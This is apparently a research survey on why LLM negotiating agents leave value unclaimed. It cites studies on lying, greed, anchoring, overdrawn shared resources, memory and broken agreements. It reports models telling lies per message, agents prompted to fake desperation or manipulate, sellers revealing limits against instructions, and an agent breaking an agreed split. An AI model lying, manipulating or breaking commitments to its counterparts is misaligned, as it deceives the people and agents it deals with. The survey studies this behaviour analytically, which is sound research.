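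Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to use particular tactics against an ordinary GPT-4. An agent told to fake desperation and beg improved its payoff by about 20%. In the $100 game, an agent told to be cunning and insult its opponent won 82% of decided games, but its average payoff was no higher than without the instruction. It got more when the agents reached a deal, but sometimes they didn't and both got nothing. Because the instruction combined cunning with insults, false claims may have had little to do with the failed talks.

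These agents lied or schemed because their prompts told them to. In the main experiments of Zhu and colleagues, 13 models negotiated against each other without such instructions. A language model counted the lies without being shown who had written each message, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of other models and human annotators. Gemini 3 Pro told about 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 about 0.34 and Grok 4 about 0.11.

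Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 0.23 lies per message in exercises with several issues to 0.50 in the price exercise. For o4-mini-high, it rose from 0.06 to 0.47, but for Gemini 3 Pro it fell from 0.48 to 0.24. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs, urgency and rival quotes are harder to check when there is only a price to discuss. Negotiations involving Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the price exercise still ended in a deal 95.1% of the time.

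Lying seems to have helped the liar slightly. Among 3,270 deals in exercises with several issues, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point larger share of the joint gain. A difference in computation accuracy had no detectable effect on the share. However, the analysis included only deals that left both sides better off than their fallbacks, so it can't show how often lies prevented a deal or how often bad arithmetic led an agent to accept a loss.

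A separate exercise, *SnyderMed*, is more informative about efficiency. Two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer with several terms, and Zhu and colleagues report the average share of the maximum joint gain that the models achieved in the deals they closed. The table compares this share with the models' lies and computation accuracy in the other multi-issue exercises.

| Model | Lies per message | Computation accuracy | Share of maximum joint gain |
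|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.20 | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| Grok 4 | 0.07 | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Grok 3 | 0.08 | 15.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 5.4% | 80.5% |
| o4-mini-high | 0.06 | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 12.0% | 75.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro lied the most but came close to the maximum joint gain, while o4-mini-high rarely lied but lost over a fifth of it. Across all 13 models, joint gain has a correlation of about 0.3 with lying and about 0.6 with accuracy, so models that lied more did slightly better, if anything. Thirteen averages from different exercises are thin evidence, and accurate models are probably better at negotiating for other reasons too. But if lying were a major cause of inefficient deals, we would expect some sign of it here.

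### Agents told to be honest lose almost as much

The strongest evidence against lying as the main cause comes from *Mind or Message?*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied honesty directly. Agents from two model families negotiated 160 times over job offers and supply contracts. The researchers told agents in the honest condition to describe their priorities truthfully and explicitly allowed agents in the strategic condition to misrepresent theirs.

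Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible settings each, so there were 3,125 possible agreements. Each agent had a private table showing how many points every setting was worth to it. On two issues, the agents could gain by trading, because each issue mattered more to one agent than to the other. On a third, they wanted opposite settings and cared equally. The fourth was "compatible", meaning that both wanted the same setting and only had to discover that they agreed. The fifth mattered little to either. Li and colleagues calculated the value of every possible agreement, so they knew the exact efficient frontier.

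The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of negotiations, but only one of these 154 deals (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient. The average loss is more informative, because this measure counts even nearly efficient deals as inefficient. On average, the deals left 20.5% of the attainable joint value unused. In 76.6% of them, the agents also missed the best setting on the compatible issue.

| Condition | Share of attainable joint value lost |
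|---|---|
| Honest | 19.5% |
| Strategic | 21.6% |
| Average of all deals acceptable to both sides | 24.1% |

The difference between the honest and strategic conditions was 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.8, so it could easily be due to chance. Even at the upper end of the interval, permission to lie would account for less than a quarter of the loss in the strategic condition. Agents in both conditions did only a little better than a random choice among the deals that both sides would accept, and on the compatible issue they did no better than a random choice.

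Li and colleagues then looked for another explanation by testing how well the agents understood each other. After a negotiation, a model that read the transcript and one side's private table identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. It recognised the compatible issue only 36.9% of the time. Its estimates of the worst deal the other side would accept were off by 22.9 points on average, on a 100-point scale.

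Part of the problem was that the model attributed its own priorities to other negotiators. The researchers had it reread the same transcripts as an outside reader, changing only the private table that set its priorities. It correctly identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when they didn't. The negotiator's words and offers were identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from the reader's own priorities.

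Projection can produce the same bad deal as a lie. If B's agent assumes that A also cares most about compute, it won't suggest the swap that would raise both utilities from 12 to 18, even if A's agent never said anything false. But Li and colleagues don't show that projection caused the poor deals. Negotiations in which the agents were better understood lost 20.0% of the value, compared with 21.3% for the rest. A single model answered all the questions about what the negotiators wanted, and another might project less.

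The comparison between honest and strategic agents measures only the effect of allowing agents to misrepresent their priorities, and Li and colleagues don't report how often agents lied. If strategic agents rarely lied, or honest agents lied despite their instructions, the two conditions may have differed less than intended, so frequent lying could do more damage than the comparison shows.

The experiment also doesn't test unintended false claims. An honest agent can misread its table, miscalculate an offer or invent a constraint, even when told to be truthful. Such mistakes could have occurred in both conditions, so they could account for some of the 19.5% loss among honest agents. To find out how much, researchers would have to check every statement against the private tables and compare otherwise identical negotiations with and without the false ones.

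Agents can also lose a lot of value when they can't make any claims. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, without exchanging messages. A buyer and a seller traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. When agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the attainable gain and Grok 4.7 realised 97.4%. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, these figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. With both models, sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and profitable trades failed even though all the information was true.

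## How greedy proposals lead to waste or breakdown

If the other side accepts a greedy proposal, the agreement can be unfair but still Pareto-efficient, like the 22–6 division in the bandwidth example. Greed lowers efficiency when B refuses and both tenants get 8, when they argue so long that the deal loses much of its value, or when their demands overdraw the pool.

### When a greedy demand pays

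A greedy proposal can be a sensible gamble. Suppose A and B each get 8 if they reach no deal, and A can either propose the 18–18 division, which B will certainly accept, or make a final offer of 21–9. The second offer gives B only 1 more than no deal, and B's agent may refuse it by mistake or because its instructions forbid lopsided deals. If B accepts with probability p, A's expected payoff is 21p + 8(1 − p), which is more than 18 if p is above 10/13, or about 77%.

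If p is 80%, one negotiation in five ends without a deal. A still expects 18.4, slightly more than it would get from the even division, but B expects 8.8 instead of 18. A's agent may therefore benefit its owner on average while reducing the two tenants' combined total.

Delay can hurt even the agent that gets its way. Suppose each agent's gain over its fallback shrinks by 10% with every extra round, and A turns down the 18–18 division to hold out for 21–9. If B gives in after three more rounds, A's gain of 13 has shrunk to 9.5, less than the 10 it would have gained by accepting 18–18 at once. The agents' combined gain is 10.2 instead of 20.

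A refusal does much less harm if the talks can continue with little loss and the proposer learns from the refusal, as the Bayesian programs did in the chip game.

### The Nash demand game

The Nash demand game is a simpler version of the case in which both tenants submit their demands at the same time. Two players each demand part of a pool of 10. If their demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing.

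Every exact division of the pool is both Pareto-efficient and a Nash equilibrium. If one player demands 3, the other can do no better than to demand 7. As with the tenants, both players demanding everything is also an equilibrium, and here it leaves them with nothing. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a game has several equilibria, the theory alone doesn't predict which one will occur.

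*Symbiotic Agents* claims that greed shifts the equilibrium away from Pareto efficiency, and the game helps to test this. Greed could lead the agents to a bad equilibrium. If each expects the other to demand everything, both may demand 10 and keep doing so. The rules, the payoffs and the set of equilibria would not have changed, so a credible suggestion to split the pool 5–5 could be enough for the agents to reach a deal.

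Greed could also change the agents' payoffs. Suppose their instructions make them treat any share below 6 as worse than no deal. No division can satisfy both, so the efficient equilibria disappear and only breakdown is left. Suggesting 5–5 won't help, because both agents would rather have no deal. The breakdown is inefficient for the companies they represent, which would both prefer 5 to nothing, but not by the agents' own standards.

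Many failures probably involve no equilibrium. If both players demand 7, they get nothing, but either could have had 3 by asking for 3. The agents have misjudged each other. Researchers can't distinguish this case from the other two just by counting failed talks. They would have to check whether an agent could have gained by changing only its own demand, and what payoffs the agents were really pursuing.

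### What agents demand when nobody tells them to be greedy

Researchers tell almost every negotiating agent to look after its own side, so greed counts as prompted here only if the instructions go further, such as telling the agent to take as much as possible or to ignore everyone else's interests.

Without such instructions, language models tend to ask for too little in the Nash demand game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the pool. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%. Two players with demands in that range leave 18% to 36% of the pool unclaimed, while two players who each demand 51% get nothing. These are averages, so they don't show how often a particular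 pair's demands exceeded the pool.

Repeated play should reduce the waste from modest demands. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models this mathematically. A player whose low demand succeeded asks for more the next time and expects the other player to do the same, until they have distributed the whole pool. However, both players may raise their demands too far and together ask for more than the pool contains.

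A model's behaviour in other games doesn't predict how much it will demand in bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Cooperation rates in this game ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Affonso found that models with high rates did not demand less in bargaining.

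However, agents are sometimes greedy without being prompted to be. In the trading game and auctions of Erdogan and colleagues, some agents demanded more once they knew exactly how much the other side stood to gain, perhaps because they could then see how much there was to claim.

### Agents told to be greedy

The best-known experiment on prompted greed is a six-party game in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 agents negotiate over a large construction project. The game has five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total score that it will accept.

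The party that leads the project opens with its ideal deal. After 24 turns of discussion, it makes a final proposal, which passes if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the leading party and the party that funds the project. If the proposal fails, every party gets only its minimum.

In the standard version, the researchers told all six agents to seek a balanced deal and accommodate the others. In the greedy versions, they told one or two agents to maximise their own scores while still aiming for an agreement. They never told an agent which deals to propose.

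| Greedy parties | Final deal acceptable to at least five parties | Final deal acceptable to all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 33% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 15% |
| One party that wants limits on the project | 57% | 30% |
| The leading party | 27% | 9% |

Each row comes from 20 games, so the difference between 81% and 57% amounts to about five games and could be due to chance. The drop to 27% is too large for that. A greedy leading party can write its demands directly into the final proposal, but any other greedy party has to persuade the leading party through messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that this sometimes worked, and the final deal over-rewarded the greedy agent at the expense of the others, including the leading party.

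García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the experiment with other models, playing ten games per condition. A greedy agent reduced the share of games with an acceptable final deal from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o mini and from 100% to 30% with Qwen2.5-32B. The parties' scores also became more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all parties have the same score and approaches 1 when one party has everything, rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.12 to 0.19 for Qwen.

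Sabotage did less damage than greed. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the negotiation, 70% to 100% of games still ended in an acceptable deal. The other five parties can pass a deal without the saboteur, which probably explains much of the difference.

The reproduction therefore supports the finding that greedy instructions cause breakdowns, but it also shows that the game is a weak measure of the quality of the deals that agents do reach. After correcting an error in the original code, García and colleagues counted 77 acceptable deals, 62 of which are on the Pareto frontier. Parties that reach an acceptable deal therefore usually cannot improve it for one party without hurting another. Acceptable deals still differ in joint value, with average scores across the six parties ranging from 51.5 to 69.8.

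It is also unclear how much the agents' conversation matters. García and colleagues had the leading party write a final proposal alone, using only the public project description and its own scores. GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in 90% of these games, compared with 80% when six agents talked. With greedy instructions, the lone agent failed every time, with both GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Greed can cause a breakdown in this game without any hard bargaining, because an agent that plans only for itself proposes a deal that too few parties can accept. Talking helped Qwen somewhat, since the six-agent version succeeded in 30% of greedy games.

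### Toxic and vulnerable agents in a mobile network

An experiment in *MAESTRO* is closer to the setting of the original claim. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues had two GPT-4o agents negotiate the data rate of a shared base station. A cost agent wanted the lowest possible rate, a quality agent wanted the highest, and each knew the other's goal. The researchers treated about 50 Mbps as a fair middle ground.

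Each agent had one of five personalities. A normal agent negotiates ethically and logically, an agreeable one tends to give in, and a disagreeable one often objects. A vulnerable agent is very agreeable and easy to manipulate, and a toxic agent is very disagreeable and tries to manipulate others. Each pair played 50 games of at most five rounds.

| Cost agent | Quality agent | Average final rate |
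|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 55 Mbps |
| Agreeable | Disagreeable | 64 Mbps |
| Vulnerable | Disagreeable | 72 Mbps |
| Vulnerable | Toxic | 100 Mbps |
| Normal | Toxic | 83 Mbps |
| Disagreeable | Toxic | 51 Mbps |
| Disagreeable | Disagreeable | 52–57 Mbps |
| Toxic | Toxic | No agreement |

Personality clearly changed who got what, but most of these results don't show a loss of efficiency. The agents had opposite interests in a single rate, so any rate they agreed on was Pareto-efficient, even the 100 Mbps that the toxic agent extracted from the vulnerable one. The toxic pair is the clearest case of waste, because they reached no deal.

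Some of the averages are also hard to interpret, partly because the researchers recorded each agent's final position whether or not the two had agreed. Results for games between a disagreeable and a toxic agent varied widely around the average of 51 Mbps. Although that average looks fair, some of those games may have ended with one agent far above 51 and the other far below.

Tough bargaining did not in itself lead to bad rates, since two disagreeable agents ended up with about the same rates as two normal ones. But normal pairs settled in about 7 seconds, while pairs with a disagreeable or toxic agent and no especially compliant partner took 20 to 40 seconds and sometimes failed to agree. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues consider such delays acceptable for service agreements but a possible problem for decisions the network must make in real time.

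The experiment can't isolate the effect of greed, because the toxic prompt combines stubborn demands with manipulation. A prompt that told an agent only to hold out for a high rate might have produced different results.

### Opening offers and anchoring

Most agents don't have instructions to be toxic, but they can still open with an extreme offer. The early number may then pull the final deal towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Bianchi and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.716 between the first price a seller asked and the price the agents finally agreed on. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rank in the same order.)

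Much of this may come from the agents' habit of splitting the difference. Their next offer tended to be close to the average of the last two. Suppose a seller opens at $60, a buyer answers with $30, and both then follow this rule exactly. The offers go to $45, $37.50, $41.25 and so on, and settle at $40. If the seller opens at $90 and the buyer still answers with $30, they settle at $50, so the seller gains $10 by adding $30 to an arbitrary first offer.

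In general, the price ends up at one third of the first offer plus two thirds of the second. Under this rule, the second offer matters more, so an extreme opening helps the side that makes it only if the other side doesn't respond with an extreme offer of its own. Order can also matter in practice. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a lower average price when the buyer made the first offer.

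Anchoring on price changes how agents divide the surplus without reducing it, as long as they reach a deal. In the supply-chain game of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, only the quantity affects the total surplus. When sellers moved first, the correlation between opening and final terms was 0.381 for the payment and 0.164 for the quantity. When buyers moved first, the payment also stayed closer to the opening offer than the quantity did. Anchoring in this game therefore affected the division of the surplus more than its size.

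Extreme offers may also come from the prompt. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models each negotiate the sale of a house 100 times. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and each knew only its own limit. In an earlier study with the same set-up, people typically settled at $230,000.

With all four models, the buyers' offers centred on $225,000, the seller's secret minimum. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at that price, which left the seller with no gain, while GPT-4.1-nano settled at $228,500 and o4-mini at $226,300. When the researchers varied the two sides' bargaining power, the models often ended up at one end of the range or the other, largely regardless of which side was stronger.

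Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to reason about the opponent. But the buyers may have repeated a number from their instructions. The printed prompts for strong and weak buyers both give $225,000 as the buyer's target price, and a buyer that didn't know the seller's limit is unlikely to have hit it so precisely by chance.

Several of the seller models also revealed their minimum price early, even though this violated their instructions, so the one-sided outcomes came partly from a lack of resistance. A price of $225,000 is still Pareto-efficient. The study's tables give typical prices but not the share of talks that failed, so they can't show whether extreme offers destroyed any value.

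### Opening bids that ask for too much bandwidth

Anchoring can waste resources if the agents settle on more than they need. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases* gives an example in which two agents share 60 MHz of radio bandwidth. One manages broadband traffic, which may take up to 50 milliseconds, and the other manages urgent traffic, which must arrive within 10. Both save energy by using less bandwidth.

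In one version, each agent opened with the minimum bandwidth that a simulation said it needed to meet its delay limit. These bids were cautious. Broadband delays stayed around 10 milliseconds, far below the limit, and the agents saved only about 12% of the energy. In the other version, a program drew the opening bids at random. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* reports a median energy saving of about 17.5% and a maximum of 25% across 200 trials. Broadband delays rose to as much as 25 milliseconds, still well within the limit.

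The higher opening bids wasted energy if the broadband tenant cares only about staying below its limit, but if it values every millisecond, the lower bids merely saved energy by giving up speed.

The experiment also doesn't show that randomness caused the improvement. According to the published code, the random broadband bids ranged from 60% to 110% of the estimated requirement and were most often near 90%, whereas the fixed bid was about 105%. The agents may have saved energy simply because they started lower, which the experiment could have tested with a fixed low bid.

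The experiment also doesn't measure how greedy the model is, because a program calculated every opening bid and the prompt ordered the model, a small one with a billion parameters, to repeat it exactly. In later rounds, the program also told the agents whether to raise or lower their bids and by how much. The results show that the opening bid can affect where such a procedure ends, regardless of who chooses that bid.

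### Overdrawing a shared reserve

In the cases so far, the agents lost one deal when a demand was refused. In a commons, a shared resource that regrows, taking too much today reduces what everyone can take later. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, became the standard test of how LLM agents handle this problem. In its best-known version, the agents fish in the same lake for up to 12 months and discuss their catches between rounds.

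*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version of the fishing game without discussion. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches at the same time, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to 100. If the stock falls below 5, it collapses.

Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 units, and the fish left each month double. If each agent catches 10 units a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the agents catch 600 units over a year. If each takes 12, 40 units remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month 20 remain, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 units but can get only 40, and the lake is empty. They have caught 160 units instead of 600 because each wanted two more units a month, which would not look greedy to someone who saw only one month's catch.

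Most groups of LLM agents in GovSim failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which extends the simulation to agents with unequal power, attributes most of these failures to agents' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. It also cites later work by Willis and colleagues, whose agents managed a resource more sustainably when they explicitly considered future consequences.

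Newer models have the same difficulty when resources are scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. In each run, four copies of the same model managed electricity for four users who produced some of their own power. At night, the models could use the users' private batteries, cut consumption or draw on a shared reserve. The reserve refilled fastest at a medium level and more slowly when it ran low.

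The researchers told each agent only to keep its own service running. The agents couldn't communicate or see how much the others had taken from the shared reserve. When their combined demand didn't exceed the reserve's maximum replenishment rate, all three models preserved the reserve. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three drained the reserve below the level at which it recovered fastest. At 20%, this happened between the fifth and seventh rounds. The agents then had to rely more on fallback energy, and the reserve lost capacity.

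The agents mostly seem to have asked for what they needed at the time, even though their requests look greedy. In the harsher condition, their requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum replenishment, almost the same as their combined demand of 1.2 times. The figure varied by model from 1.04 to 1.48. Agents can therefore overdraw a pool even if none of them makes an outrageous claim.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that users who looked after only their own service, but valued the next round's service at 95% of the current round's, would sustain the reserve. The models' behaviour resembled the outcome for users who gave the future much less weight. This comparison covers only how the reserve changed over time, so it doesn't prove that the models were impatient. They may have failed to foresee the decline.

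These agents had no way to agree on limits. Giving agents a way to do so may not be enough if any of them has to make a sacrifice. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents manage a GovSim fishery and can write their own rules as short computer programs. The rules can penalize excessive catches, move resources between agents or remove a member from the group. In the hardest setting, the fishery can't support all five agents through fishing alone. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group, including rules that removed members, but they almost never voted for the removals.

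## What a shared chat history helps and what it harms

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Whenever an agent has to speak or decide, a program sends the model a prompt, and the model has only that text and its training to go on. A shared chat history is the part of the prompt that all the agents receive. It contains their earlier messages and offers, and often the results of earlier rounds, but not their private instructions or reasoning.

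With a shared chat history, an agent can refer to "the split we used last time" and expect the other to know what it means. But agents can still make false claims and break promises. In experiments, agents needed a shared record to avoid ordering the same resources, but they also repeated poor deals from it and sometimes ignored what they had just agreed to.

### A game with private projects and a common pool

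The most detailed evidence comes from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), a Stanford University study in which pairs of agents buy from a common pool. In each round, the pool holds ten units of wood at $1 each, ten of stone at $1.50 and six of gold at $3. Each agent has $18 to spend, can buy at most two kinds of resource, and has three private projects that turn particular bundles of resources into points.

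Each agent can send the other up to five messages, and then both place their orders independently. If the two orders together exceed the supply of any resource, both agents get nothing. Otherwise, each learns what the other bought, but not how many points the other earned. A game lasts four rounds.

In one game, Qwen 3.5 Flash could earn 9 points from every three units of stone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could earn 9 points from three units of stone and one of wood, or 4 points from two units of stone. Their other projects were worth less. If Qwen took six units of stone and Sonnet took four, they would earn 18 and 9 points, for a total of 27. The highest possible total was 29, but it required one agent to take nine units of stone and earn 27 points while the other earned only 2.

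Yao and colleagues varied how much the agents' interests conflicted. They measured this by dividing the highest joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself. The ratio was about 0.5 in games with strong conflict, 0.8 with some conflict and 1.0 with none. They also varied whether agents kept the same partner and the same projects. Sonnet, Qwen and GPT-5 mini played in all six possible pairings, totaling 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

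The researchers used only games that every model had solved alone, in a single attempt, when it could see both agents' projects. So the models were able to do the calculation, but one success doesn't show that a model would find the answer every time. The problem is also easier when a model has all the facts than in the middle of a negotiation.

Yao and colleagues report two main measures. Efficiency is the share of the highest possible joint reward that the agents earned, and the optimum rate is the share of rounds in which they earned all of it. The optimum rate is a harsh measure when interests conflict. In the stone game, the 18–9 division is Pareto-efficient and yields 93% of the highest total, but the optimum rate counts it as a failure. An agent told to maximise its own reward has no reason to settle for 2 points unless it expects the other agent to return the favour.

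Taking turns would solve this. If the agents alternate between 27 points for one and 2 for the other, each has 29 after two rounds, compared with 27 if they alternate between 18 and 9. A shared history should be especially useful for taking turns, because the agent that gives way first needs the other to remember it. Yet in games with fixed projects, the higher earner changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and agents alternated throughout in just 2.2% of games.

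### Talking prevents most overdraws

To find out what conversation contributes, Yao and colleagues had copies of each model play some games in silence.

| Conflict of interest | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Overdrawn rounds without talk | Overdrawn rounds with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| Some | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

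The silent agents still saw each other's earlier purchases, but this didn't help them much. Under strong conflict, their efficiency averaged about 17% when both agents kept their memory and 19% when one agent's memory was wiped after every round. These averages come from few games, but they suggest that seeing past purchases is a poor substitute for discussing the next one.

Most of the remaining loss came from overdraws. Under strong conflict, the talking agents missed 36.8% of the attainable reward, and 30.5 of those percentage points came from overdrawn rounds, which earned nothing. In the other rounds, the agents earned about 91% of what was possible. They therefore lost much less reward by choosing slightly worse divisions than by ordering the same units twice.

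The games without conflict are the most useful for judging the role of lies and greed. Both agents could earn their personal maximum at the same time, so neither had anything to gain by misleading the other or taking more than it needed. They still lost 12.8% of the reward. An agent can often reach its maximum in several ways, and some of these are incompatible with the other agent's plans.

But the agents didn't know that their interests were compatible, so some may have bluffed anyway. The prompt may have encouraged this, because its example of the reply format included a private thought that ended, "I should bluff."

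### When one agent loses its memory

In half of the main games, the program erased one agent's history after every round. The table shows how this changed the optimum rate when each model played a copy of itself. The first figure in each cell is for pairs in which both agents kept their history, and the second is for pairs in which one agent lost it.

| Model | Strong conflict | Some conflict | No conflict |
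|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43% → 35% | 69% → 64% | 90% → 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% → 30% | 48% → 59% | 81% → 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 40% → 25% | 54% → 34% | 38% → 50% |

On average, the optimum rate fell by 6.3 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 7.7 for Qwen, but rose by about 4 for Sonnet. Sonnet used all its messages more often, while the other two models tended to place their orders early. Yao and colleagues think these longer conversations helped Sonnet cope with a new partner. The drop for the other models may not be due to memory alone, because agents also read in the prompt that they would face a different opponent each round, which gave them less reason to build goodwill.

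When there was no conflict, Qwen did better without its memory, probably because with it, Qwen kept repeating mediocre deals. In rounds where Qwen pairs had avoided an overdraw but could have earned more, pairs with their memory intact repeated the same purchases in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 for pairs in which one agent had lost its memory.

All three models were quick to correct obvious failures. Across games with fixed projects, agents repeated their purchases after only 0.6% of overdraws, but after 29.2% of rounds that went smoothly and still left points unclaimed. Zero points made it easy to tell that something had gone wrong, but agents couldn't tell from a decent score that a better deal existed, and the program revealed the highest possible total only after the last round.

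Much longer histories can also make agents less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. The agents couldn't talk, but their prompts listed everyone's choices from up to 80 previous rounds. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two past rounds in its prompt and 20.6% with 80.

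Liu and colleagues tested whether length itself was the problem by replacing the real history with an equally long one in which everyone had cooperated. This restored much of the cooperation, so the history's content mattered more than its length. A single betrayal stays in a long history for many rounds and can provoke retaliation, which stays there too. Agents that can discuss a betrayal might recover more easily, but this experiment didn't test that.

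### Why full information is not enough

Yao and colleagues tested whether the agents failed mainly because they didn't know enough about each other. They put both agents' project details into both prompts, and Qwen and GPT-5 mini then played another 120 games.

| Measure | Private projects | Projects known to both |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Overdrawn rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Optimum rate | 52.9% | 50.0% |
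| Equal splits that missed the optimum | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Repetition of suboptimal purchases | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with a broken commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

The information helped, mostly by preventing overdraws. The largest gain came under strong conflict between lasting partners, whose efficiency rose from 78.1% to 89.0%. But the optimum rate did not reliably improve. Even in games without conflict, where the optimum required no sacrifice from either agent, it fell from 69.4% to 64.4%.

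Agents also became twice as likely to repeat purchases that fell short of the optimum. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents settle on an early plan and then don't renegotiate. Repeating these purchases is clearly wasteful in games without conflict. In games with conflict, some of the repeated deals may have been sensible compromises like the 18–9 division, which an agent has reason to keep if it would lose by moving to the joint optimum.

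Some of the benefit of full information may come from removing a confusion that the game created. Each agent had its own projects called A, B and C, with different requirements from the other agent's. In one game, an agent explained what its project C needed, and the other replied that project C needed something else. Both statements were true, since each agent was describing its own project, but they looked like fabricated claims. A language model that labelled the transcripts found incompatible beliefs about the task in 37.5% of this pair's rounds with private projects and in 1.0% when both agents knew all the details.

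A study of car sales also suggests that knowing the other side's preferences isn't enough to reach an efficient agreement. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), informed agents formed fairly accurate beliefs about their partners, but asking agents to plan trades between issues produced no clear gain in efficiency. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller added accessories and asked to return the allowance to $5,000. Each proposal was reasonable from its proposer's point of view, but the two plans worked against each other.

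*When Plans Collide*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, divides the problem into three stages: learning what a partner needs, agreeing on a joint plan and carrying it out. It finds failures at every stage. Like the game of Yao and colleagues, its game has two agents, a shared pool, private projects and repeated rounds of talk. The two abstracts also closely resemble each other, so the paper is probably a further analysis of the same game and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

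### Equal splits and first proposals

Agents can form a poor joint plan without anyone lying or asking for too much, for example by dividing a resource equally because it seems fair. In the stone game, five units each would give Qwen 9 points and Sonnet 13. Qwen can't use its fifth unit, so if it took four and Sonnet took six, Qwen would still earn 9 points and Sonnet would earn 18.

Agents requested equal quantities of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. About half of these rounds, or 6.1% of all rounds, missed the optimum, though some possibly did so for reasons other than the equal split. Showing both agents all the projects nearly eliminated the pattern, probably because they could see how far an equal split would fall short of the optimum.

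An agent can also accept the first proposal before it knows enough to judge it. In 12.9% of rounds, an agent told its partner how much of a resource to take, usually in the first message. When this happened in the opening round of a game with fixed projects, the partner took exactly the proposed amount in 20.4% of cases. Across the experiment, Sonnet complied most often and GPT-5 mini least often.

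The figures from Yao and colleagues only partly support their claim that this habit locks agents into bad outcomes more often than not. In those opening rounds, agents followed 12.2% of the proposals and reached the optimum, and followed another 8.2% and missed it. Following the first proposal missed the optimum more often than it reached it only in games where the projects changed every round, where the figures were 14.4% and 20.9%. An early proposal can be a useful starting point, particularly when little time is left, but agents need to check it against both sides' needs.

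Neither habit requires a false statement or an excessive demand. An agent that accepts too little may cause waste, just as one that asks for too much does. In *Mind or Message?*, Li and colleagues similarly found that agents told to be honest still left about a fifth of the value unused.

### Agreements broken at the moment of purchase

Broken commitments are more serious because they are common in overdrawn rounds. The model that labelled the transcripts marked a broken commitment in 41.7% of overdrawn rounds, compared with 7.4% of rounds that reached the optimum. Its labels matched those of human annotators reasonably well in a sample of 40 rounds. However, "commitment" included one-sided statements that were specific enough for the partner to rely on, such as an agent saying it was leaning towards a particular resource, so not every case was a broken agreement.

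The stone game shows how an agreement can fail. Qwen proposed taking six units of stone and leaving four for Sonnet. Sonnet accepted and placed its order. Qwen then calculated that nearly all the stone would earn it 27 points, announced that it would take ten units, and ordered them. The orders totaled 14 units, so both agents got nothing.

Greed was part of the cause, since Qwen tried to take more than its agreed share. But a greedy agent that understood the situation would have ordered six units and earned 18 points. Qwen had noted in its private reasoning that Sonnet was buying stone, yet it expected Sonnet to get some after Qwen took all ten units.

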